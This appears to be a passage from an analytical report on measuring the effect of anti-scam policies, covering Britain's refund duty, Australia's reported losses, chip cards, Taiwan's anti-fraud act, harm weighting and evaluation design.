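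Any error from using claims to measure scams would probably make the duty look less effective, because more generous refunds give victims more reason to claim. If the share of victims who claim rose from 45 to 50 per cent, a 21 per cent fall in claims would mean a 29 per cent fall in scams. For reporting alone to explain the fall in claims, that share would have had to drop by about a fifth, for example from 50 to 40 per cent, despite the more generous refunds.

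Critics of refund rules worry that people who expect their money back will take less care, which economists call moral hazard. A&O Shearman's *UK PSR independent review of APP reimbursement policy* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the regulator sees no evidence of a significant effect.

The rejection rate usually cited is weak evidence of how customers behave, because it reflects how banks behave at least as much. Banks rejected about 3 per cent of claims because the customer had been careless, but one firm did so in over a quarter of cases and others never did. Firms also told the evaluators that the standard of care was hard to apply. The rate of false claims by customers has the same weakness, as banks confirmed them in only 0.2 per cent of cases but a few suspect more.

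Low awareness is better evidence, because a refund can't make people careless if they have never heard of it. The firms outside the old code also provide evidence, since refunds became much more generous for their customers than for other people. These firms tended to have the highest fraud rates, and the five firms whose customers had sent scammers the most, relative to payments, cut those losses by 43 to 88 per cent. Any effect of greater carelessness must have been small compared with that of tighter controls.

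Neither point shows what will happen once most people know about the refunds. Carelessness is most likely to appear in small scams, and the number of low-value scam payments did rise in spring and summer 2025. But much of that rise may come from scammers splitting one theft into several payments. In advance-fee scams, where victims pay a fee or deposit for something that never arrives, payments doubled in 2025 while cases rose by 38 per cent. The regulator plans to consult formally on the refund rules in December 2026, according to the PSR's *APP scams policy roadmap*.

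### Australia's fall and partial return

Australia's reported scam losses fell about 35 per cent, from A$3.1 billion in 2022 to A$2.7 billion in 2023 and A$2.0 billion in 2024, then rose to A$2.18 billion in 2025 (National Anti-Scam Centre, *Targeting scams*, 2026). The government set up the centre in July 2023 to combine reports from several bodies and help block scam websites, adverts and phone numbers.

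The national fraud survey only partly matches the fall in reported losses. Averaged across calendar years to match the survey's years, which end in June, reported losses fell from about A$2.9 billion in 2022-23 to A$2.4 billion in 2023-24 and A$2.1 billion in 2024-25. In 2023-24 the share of people scammed rose by 24 per cent while reported losses fell by 18 per cent, so the reported loss per victim dropped by about a third. Victims may have lost less each, or those with large losses may have become less likely to report. In 2024-25 the share of people scammed and reported losses both fell by a little over a tenth. The survey also counts people who lost nothing, so it can't confirm that the money lost fell in either year.

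Part of the 2025 rise comes from changes in how losses are counted. Losses that victims reported to the companies regulator rose by 45 per cent, which made up about a quarter of the national increase. The centre links this rise to a simpler online form and one large case with many overseas victims. The exchange that collects the banks' data also stopped disclosing which banks its figures include.

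Losses to investment scams fell 11 per cent, while losses in the "other" category rose 50 per cent. This could be displacement or a change in how the contributing bodies label scams.

A fall in scam reports doesn't show that fewer people are losing money, because most people who report to Scamwatch, the main public reporting service, have lost nothing. In 2025 reports to Scamwatch fell by 20 per cent, but the number of reports with a loss rose by 26 per cent. In the first half of 2026 reports fell by 11 per cent and losses rose by 1 per cent. Information Age's *Australians are dodging scams but losing more money* (2026) concludes that people are avoiding more scams and that the remaining victims lose more, but this doesn't follow from those figures.

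Nearly the whole fall in Scamwatch reports that year came from scams that began with a text message, which fell from 77,365 to 29,058, according to MPA's *Scam losses rise to $2.18bn despite steadier reporting*. Fewer scam texts are welcome, but we can infer little from this drop about how many people paid.

The 2026 figures also combine two services whose reported losses moved in opposite directions. Scamwatch's reports fell by 15 per cent and its losses by 10 per cent from the 108,305 reports and A$174.8 million given in FX News Group's *Australians report more than 108k scams, financial losses of $175M*. Losses reported to ReportCyber, the police-linked service for online crime, must therefore have risen by about 6 per cent. Neither service includes the banks' own reports, which were the largest source of reported losses in 2025.

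Information Age credits some of the improvement to a new register of text senders and to a check that warns customers when an account name looks wrong. The register can't explain much of the improvement, because at the end of 2025 it was a pilot with 71 sender names and wasn't due to become compulsory until July 2026. The name check is a more plausible cause, but the only result so far comes from one bank, Bankwest, whose customers' scam losses fell by 43 per cent in a year.

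Australia's main law is too new to judge. The Scams Prevention Framework, which parliament passed in February 2025, requires banks, phone companies and digital platforms to prevent and disrupt scams. When the 2025 losses came out, Financial Rights Legal Centre's *Wrong direction* described the framework as still "gathering dust". It began on 1 July 2026, according to Information Age, so it can't have caused the fall in losses to 2024 or the rise in 2025. Because it covers several industries, it should leave scammers fewer gaps than a rule on banks alone, but it will also be harder to tell which part worked.

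### Chip cards and online card fraud

Chip cards are the standard example of a security measure that displaced payment fraud. A criminal can copy a card's magnetic stripe but not its chip, so copied cards stopped working in shops and cash machines that read chips. Card fraud then grew online and by phone, where a buyer doesn't need the physical card.

UK Finance's figures show the later years of this change:

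| | 2016 | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses to counterfeit cards (£ million) | 36.9 | 16.3 | 4.7 |
| Losses to remote purchases with stolen card details (£ million) | 432.3 | 506.4 | 423.5 |
| Cases of counterfeit cards | 108,597 | 58,636 | 18,477 |
| Cases of remote purchases | 1,437,832 | 2,050,275 | 3,196,962 |

Displacement from counterfeit cards can't explain most of the growth in remote fraud. Between 2016 and 2018, counterfeit losses fell by £21 million while remote losses rose by £74 million, so counterfeiters who switched could account for at most about 28 per cent of the rise. Over the whole period, counterfeit losses fell by £32 million. Making up all of that online, at the 2025 average of £132 a case, would have taken about 244,000 cases, or 14 per cent of the increase in remote cases.

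More card spending explains some of the rest. UK Finance's ratio of card fraud to spending implies that card spending grew by roughly 40 per cent between 2016 and 2025. If remote losses had grown at the same rate, they would have reached about £610 million instead of £423.5 million. Remote fraud losses therefore fell per pound spent, even though the number of cases more than doubled. UK Finance attributes the smaller losses per case to extra checks such as one-time codes, which criminals now trick customers into revealing.

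These figures start too late to measure the original move, because counterfeit fraud had been falling since 2008. Measuring that would take a record of online sales from the years when chips arrived:

*fraud that moved online ≈ online fraud after − online fraud before × (online sales after ÷ online sales before)*

Suppose counterfeit fraud falls from 100 to 30 and online fraud rises from 100 to 180, while online sales grow by half. Sales growth accounts for 50 of the 80 extra units of online fraud. The other 30 are the estimated displacement, which offsets 43 per cent of the fall in counterfeit fraud. If online security improved over the same years, the estimate would be too low.

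Some counterfeit fraud moved abroad instead of online, as criminals used copied British cards in countries whose machines still read the magnetic stripe. UK Finance attributes the long decline in counterfeit fraud partly to those countries adopting chips too. Britain's refund duty has a similar gap because banks don't have to refund transfers abroad. Other countries could help close it by making the banks that receive the money pay a share of refunds.

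## Dividing a reported drop into prevention, displacement and reporting change

Three quantities determine how much of Taiwan's reported fall in fraud was prevention: what losses would have been without the measures, what share of their losses victims report, and how much fraud moved abroad. Nobody has measured any of them, but an evaluator can assign each a high and a low value, calculate the result for every combination, and see how much the results vary.

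### From 100 to 29

The calculation starts from losses on the police dashboard, which fell by 71 per cent between August 2024 and July 2026. If August 2024 is 100, July 2026 is 29. The other inputs are assumptions:

- Without the measures, losses in July 2026 would have been 100 (no change) or 80.
- Victims report the same share of the money as before, or a share 10 per cent smaller, such as 45 per cent instead of 50.
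- Of the fraud that disappeared from Taiwan, none moved to victims abroad, or half did.

*fraud prevented = (expected losses − recorded losses ÷ change in reporting rate) × (1 − share that moved abroad)*

With the least favourable values, the reporting rate is 0.9 times what it was, and 29 ÷ 0.9 gives actual losses of 32.2. Expected losses were 80, so losses in Taiwan are 47.8 lower than they would have been. Half of that moved abroad, which leaves 23.9 prevented. The full set of results is:

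| Expected losses | Reporting rate | Actual losses | Prevented if none moved abroad | Prevented if half moved abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Unchanged | 29.0 | 71.0 | 35.5 |
| 100 | Down 10% | 32.2 | 67.8 | 33.9 |
| 80 | Unchanged | 29.0 | 51.0 | 25.5 |
| 80 | Down 10% | 32.2 | 47.8 | 23.9 |

The measures therefore prevented between about 24 and 71 of the original 100, or roughly NT$3.3 billion to NT$9.9 billion a month (US$100 million to US$305 million). In the least favourable case, the recorded fall of 71 consists of 20 that would have disappeared without the measures, 3 that victims stopped reporting, 24 that moved abroad and 24 that the measures prevented.

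The range is not a confidence interval, and the true value could lie outside it. It also reflects the effect of everything Taiwan did, not the advertising law alone. The column that assumes nothing moved abroad shows the benefit to people in Taiwan, who are better off by 48 to 71 even if the gangs moved to other countries.

### Which assumption matters most

If we start from the most favourable case and change one assumption at a time, the drop in reporting lowers the result by 3, lower expected losses by 20 and the move abroad by 35.5. The drop in reporting has the smallest effect because the correction for it applies only to the remaining 29. The reporting rate would have to fall by 41 per cent to match the effect of lower expected losses.

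The share of the drop that comes from fraud moving abroad matters most and has the weakest evidence. Half is probably too high an estimate for Taiwan's fraud as a whole. Meta's staff found that the company's algorithms rerouted blocked adverts, but part of the fall in losses came from frozen bank accounts and stopped payments, and algorithms do not redirect that fraud to new victims.

Expected losses could also have been higher than 100. The Irish Times' *Banks must do more to protect Irish customers from scams, regulator says* (2026) reports that 3.9 per cent of the Irish population said they had been victims of fraud in 2019 and more than 10 per cent in 2025. If the two figures are comparable, the share grew by about 17 per cent a year. At that rate, Taiwan's expected losses would have reached about 135 by July 2026, and the measures would have prevented 106 with the other assumptions at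 their most favourable. Ireland's figures count people instead of money and span a pandemic, so they are only a reason not to treat 71 as the maximum.

Even the 29 depends on the choice of month. June 2026 gives 34, which lowers the top of the range to 66.

A smaller reported fall is much weaker evidence that fraud was prevented. Frontier Economics found that British losses to authorised push payment (APP) fraud fell by 21 per cent after the refund duty, from an index of 100 to 79. If expected losses were 100 and reporting was unchanged, prevented losses are 21. If reporting fell by 10 per cent, they are 12. If expected losses were 80, prevented losses are 1 with unchanged reporting, while with the lower reporting, actual losses are 8 higher than expected. Assuming lower reporting and lower expected losses is probably too pessimistic for Britain, where refunds give victims a reason to report,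 but a fall of a fifth still needs much better supporting evidence than a fall of seven-tenths.

### What a national total has already subtracted

The formula subtracts fraud that moved abroad but not fraud that moved from investment scams to fake shops, because the total already includes losses to fake shops. 魯's figures allow a rough breakdown by type of scam. Daily losses to investment scams fell from NT$200–300 million to about NT$30 million, and shopping scams now account for about 9 per cent of all losses.

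| Type of fraud | August 2024 | July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment scams | 60.8 | 6.7 | −54.1 |
| Shopping scams | 0.3 | 2.6 | +2.3 |
| Everything else | 38.9 | 19.7 | −19.2 |
| Total | 100 | 29 | −71 |

Even if former investment gangs committed every extra shopping scam, the total would still be right because it already includes the 2.3 from shopping scams. Subtracting the 2.3 from the 71 would count it twice, while announcing only the 89 per cent fall in investment losses would leave it out.

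A count of fraud on a single platform, such as Xiaohongshu, which Taiwan has blocked, misses any fraud that moved elsewhere. A deputy head of Taiwan's council on China policy nevertheless called the fall in fraud on the app a clear effect of the block, according to Focus Taiwan's *中国「小紅書」アクセス遮断から8カ月 関連詐欺被害は件数・金額とも大幅減／台湾* (2026).

Looking at a single category of fraud can also exaggerate bad news. According to Business Quarter, British APP losses rose by 22 per cent in the first half of 2026, but unauthorised fraud losses fell by 2 per cent, so combined losses rose by 8 per cent, to £659.5 million.

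A total nets out only what it covers. Taiwan's dashboard counts telephone and online fraud, so it would miss a gang that turned to another kind of crime. It also can't show how much fraud moved between the types inside it. If 10 units moved from investment to job scams while 10 units of job scams stopped for another reason, the job-scam line would stay flat. Evaluators therefore need the total to judge how much fraud there is and the separate types to see where it went. (The displacement quotient is for the separate types.)

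### When displaced fraud is still a gain

Criminologists call displacement benign when the new crimes do less harm than the old ones, and malign when they do more. A switch to smaller losses may not be benign if the new victims are poorer.

Economists often assume that losing the same percentage of one's wealth does the same harm to anyone, which means measuring harm by the logarithm of wealth. Suppose a student with savings of NT$50,000 loses NT$35,000 to a fake shop, and an investor with NT$20 million loses NT$1.6 million. On this assumption, the student suffers about 14 times as much harm, although the investor loses about 46 times as much money. The real difference in harm is probably smaller, since students can earn their savings back, but a shift from rich victims to poor ones could still offset much of the benefit of a fall in the amount stolen.

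Forcing scammers to work harder usually helps, because a gang that needs more time for each victim earns less and may give up. But where scam centres use forced labour, the gang may instead make trafficked people work longer hours, which no fraud statistic would record.

Some of the harm from fraud does not depend on the amount lost. The Office for National Statistics sorts the harm from crime into physical, emotional, financial, community safety and privacy, and by whether it falls on individuals, communities, institutions or society. A victim of card phishing may get all their money back from the bank, but strangers still have their personal details. Frontier Economics includes distress, anxiety, shame and loss of trust among the harms of APP fraud but does not give them a monetary value.

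### Severity weights

One way to compare different crimes is to give each type a weight and add up the weighted cases:

*total harm = cases of type 1 × weight 1 + cases of type 2 × weight 2 + …*

Sherman, Neyroud and Neyroud, in *The Cambridge Crime Harm Index*, argue that counting all crimes equally distorts risk assessments and decisions about police resources. They weight each crime by its starting point in English sentencing guidelines, expressed in days of imprisonment. The Office for National Statistics based its alternative, the Crime Severity Score, on the sentences courts actually passed. In its prototype, the weights ran from 3 for possessing cannabis to 7,979 for homicide, according to the Police Foundation (2017), a British think tank.

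The dispute is over whether to measure harm by actual sentences or by the starting points in sentencing guidelines. Actual sentences depend partly on the offender's criminal record, so crimes often committed by repeat offenders get a higher weight even if their victims suffer no more. If courts punish some ethnic groups more harshly, the weights can carry that bias into police priorities. Guideline starting points avoid the effect of criminal records, but they reflect an official body's view of what a crime deserves, which may differ from what judges do or what victims feel. The Office for National Statistics accepts that neither measure may capture the full impact.

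A single weight for "fraud" would treat the student's loss and the investor's as equal, so evaluators would need a separate weight for each type of scam. A weighted index built from police records also changes whenever recording practices do. Better police recording contributed substantially to the rise in the Crime Severity Score between 2014 and 2019, and Taiwan's 2024 redefinition would have distorted a weighted index as badly as a plain count.

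Evaluators can often avoid choosing weights by working out how heavy the new crime would have to be for the switch to do no good:

*break-even weight = cases that disappeared ÷ cases that appeared*

The table applies this to two switches from earlier sections, on the unproven assumption that the same gangs were behind both types of scam.

| Possible switch | Cases that disappeared | Cases that appeared | Break-even weight | Money lost per new case, relative to an old one |
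|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment to fake shopping, New Taipei | 3,509 | 1,552 | 2.3 | Less than a tenth |
| Fake friend to fake official, Singapore | 2,628 | 1,859 | 1.4 | About 14 times |

In New Taipei, one shopping scam would have to do as much harm as 2.3 investment scams to cancel the gain from fewer investment scams, which is hard to believe even if the new victims are poorer. In Singapore, the switch from fake-friend calls to fake-official scams would increase total harm if a fake-official scam does more than 1.4 times the harm of a fake-friend call. A fake-official scam costs victims about 14 times as much, so the switch would increase harm under almost any sensible weighting.

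### What the rules cost honest people

Verification takes time and money. A company that verifies advertisers for Google told Meta that its checks would cost at least $20 per advertiser, according to Carrier Management. If the platform passes that cost on, it is trivial for a retailer but not for a café that spends $100 a year on adverts. The cost has not been prohibitive for Google, which began verifying advertisers in 2020 and has now checked more than 90 per cent of them.

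The larger cost may be the honest advertising that verification discourages. Meta's staff calculated that about 18 per cent of its advertising business in Taiwan broke its rules on false advertising or banned products, leaving roughly $1.6 billion a year that did not. If verification discourages 1 per cent of that, legitimate firms run about $16 million less advertising a year. This is small beside even the low estimate of fraud prevented, about US$1.2 billion a year if July 2026 is typical, although that estimate also includes the effects of many other measures.

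Stricter enforcement also punishes more innocent people. If Meta banned 1,000 advertisers that it was exactly 80 per cent sure were scammers, about 200 of them would be honest, compared with 50 at its old threshold of 95 per cent. King of Computer Media complains that Meta's AI locks ordinary users out of their accounts with no way to appeal, which it calls more troublesome than the scams. It gives no numbers, and neither Meta nor Taiwan's government seems to have published any. Every report of removals should include the number of mistaken bans.

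Banks face the same trade-off with far more customers. Suppose a bank handles 10 million payments, of which 1,000 go to scammers. Its software spots 60 per cent of the scams and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of honest payments. The bank then stops 600 scams and delays about 50,000 honest payments, or about 83 for every scam stopped. Since October 2024, British law has let banks hold suspicious payments for longer. Frontier Economics found more friction for customers in some cases but little evidence of serious wider harm.

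Refunds move fraud losses from victims to banks without reducing them. Frontier Economics puts British customers' gain from the duty at £73 million a year, the same figure as the fall in fraud, but the two have different components. The customers' gain consists of £34 million in avoided losses that they would have had to bear themselves and £39 million in more generous refunds. Adding the two £73 million figures together would count the £34 million twice and treat the £39 million transfer as a saving.

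Governments pay as well. Taiwan's digital minister said in July 2026 that taking down a scam post or advert cost about NT$111 (US$3.50) and that the figure would keep falling as reports grew, according to CNA's *數發部網路詐騙通報破百萬 下架成本降至每件111元* (2026). But cost per takedown is a poor measure of value for money, because it also falls when scammers post more. The government should instead divide the cost by the fraud prevented, which requires the calculation above.

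### An evaluation that would settle the matter

The range from 24 to 71 is wide mostly because Taiwan lacks measurements it could have collected if it had planned to before the law began.

A ministry should first publish a plan that names the main outcome (for example, money lost by the date of the scam, counting reports made within 18 months), the baseline period, the control series and the types of fraud to which gangs might move. If it had committed to an average baseline, it could not later switch to the worst week. It should then run a survey before the law takes effect and repeat the same questions afterwards, so that it can estimate reporting instead of relying on an assumption.

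The hardest part is finding a comparison group, and the best way is to introduce the rule at random. Simply making a random half of advertisers verify would give a misleading answer, because scammers would move to accounts in the other half. Evaluators can measure that move by also randomising whole countries. In this invented example, a platform divides each country's advertisers into two equal groups at random, and the numbers are scam adverts per country:

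| Countries where | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has to verify | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Only group A has to verify | 40 | 130 | 170 |
| Everyone has to verify | 45 | 45 | 90 |

In the middle row, the rule cuts the country's total scam adverts by only 15 per cent, even though group A has 69 per cent fewer than group B. Group B has 30 more than it would have had without the rule, so displacement cancels half of group A's fall. When everyone has to verify, the fall is 55 per cent. The platform should choose countries that share few advertising campaigns, or rerouted adverts will inflate the totals where nobody has to verify.

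Governments often phase in rules because platforms or banks need time, and a random trial can then be run by choosing the order by lot, which protects no fewer people than any other order would. Leaving half the public unprotected is a serious objection to a trial that withholds a rule known to work.

The evaluation would also need the platforms' figures on where they showed each blocked campaign, and a count by someone other than the platforms or the responsible ministry.

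Britain came closest to this in 2025 and 2026:

| Element | Britain's refund duty | Taiwan's anti-fraud act | Meta's internal tests of verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes named in advance | Partly: written a year after the duty began and not published | None published | Unknown |
| Survey before the rule | None that matches the later ones | None found | No sign of one |
| Staggered or random start | No, all firms at once | Only by stage of the law | Compared markets with and without the rule |
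| Data from companies | Yes, from banks | Advert removals only | Yes, but only inside Meta |
| Independent count | Yes, by consultants for the regulator | No | No |

The British evaluation began in September 2025, eleven months after the duty took effect. According to the Frontier Economics technical report, the consultants set out their methods in a framework and shared it with stakeholders that December. The framework isn't public, so outsiders can't check whether the analysis followed it. Because there was no control group, the consultants wrote down how the duty was supposed to change banks' behaviour, then tested each step against data, surveys and interviews.

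The regulator's survey covered 1,448 adults, but 436 of them were victims the PSR deliberately added, so only the other 1,012 can show how common APP fraud is. About 70 of those, or 7 per cent, had been victims since November 2024, with a margin of error of about 1.6 percentage points. That rate would be a usable baseline for measuring the next rule's effect. The PSR has also promised to publish data at the end of 2026 on which platforms fraudsters use to reach victims, which should help separate the effects of bank rules from those of platform rules.

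Meta's tests were nearer to an experiment than anything a government has published, but the company has not released the full results.

Taiwan could measure the effects of its next anti-fraud plan better. The current plan ends in December 2026, and 魯 reports that the next one, for 2027 and 2028, will involve farmers, traditional markets and small businesses in fighting shopping scams. The government could survey the public before the plan starts and randomly choose which counties get the local programmes first. Comparing shopping scams by the victim's home county would show the effect of these programmes, but not of the national rules on platforms, which reach every county at once.
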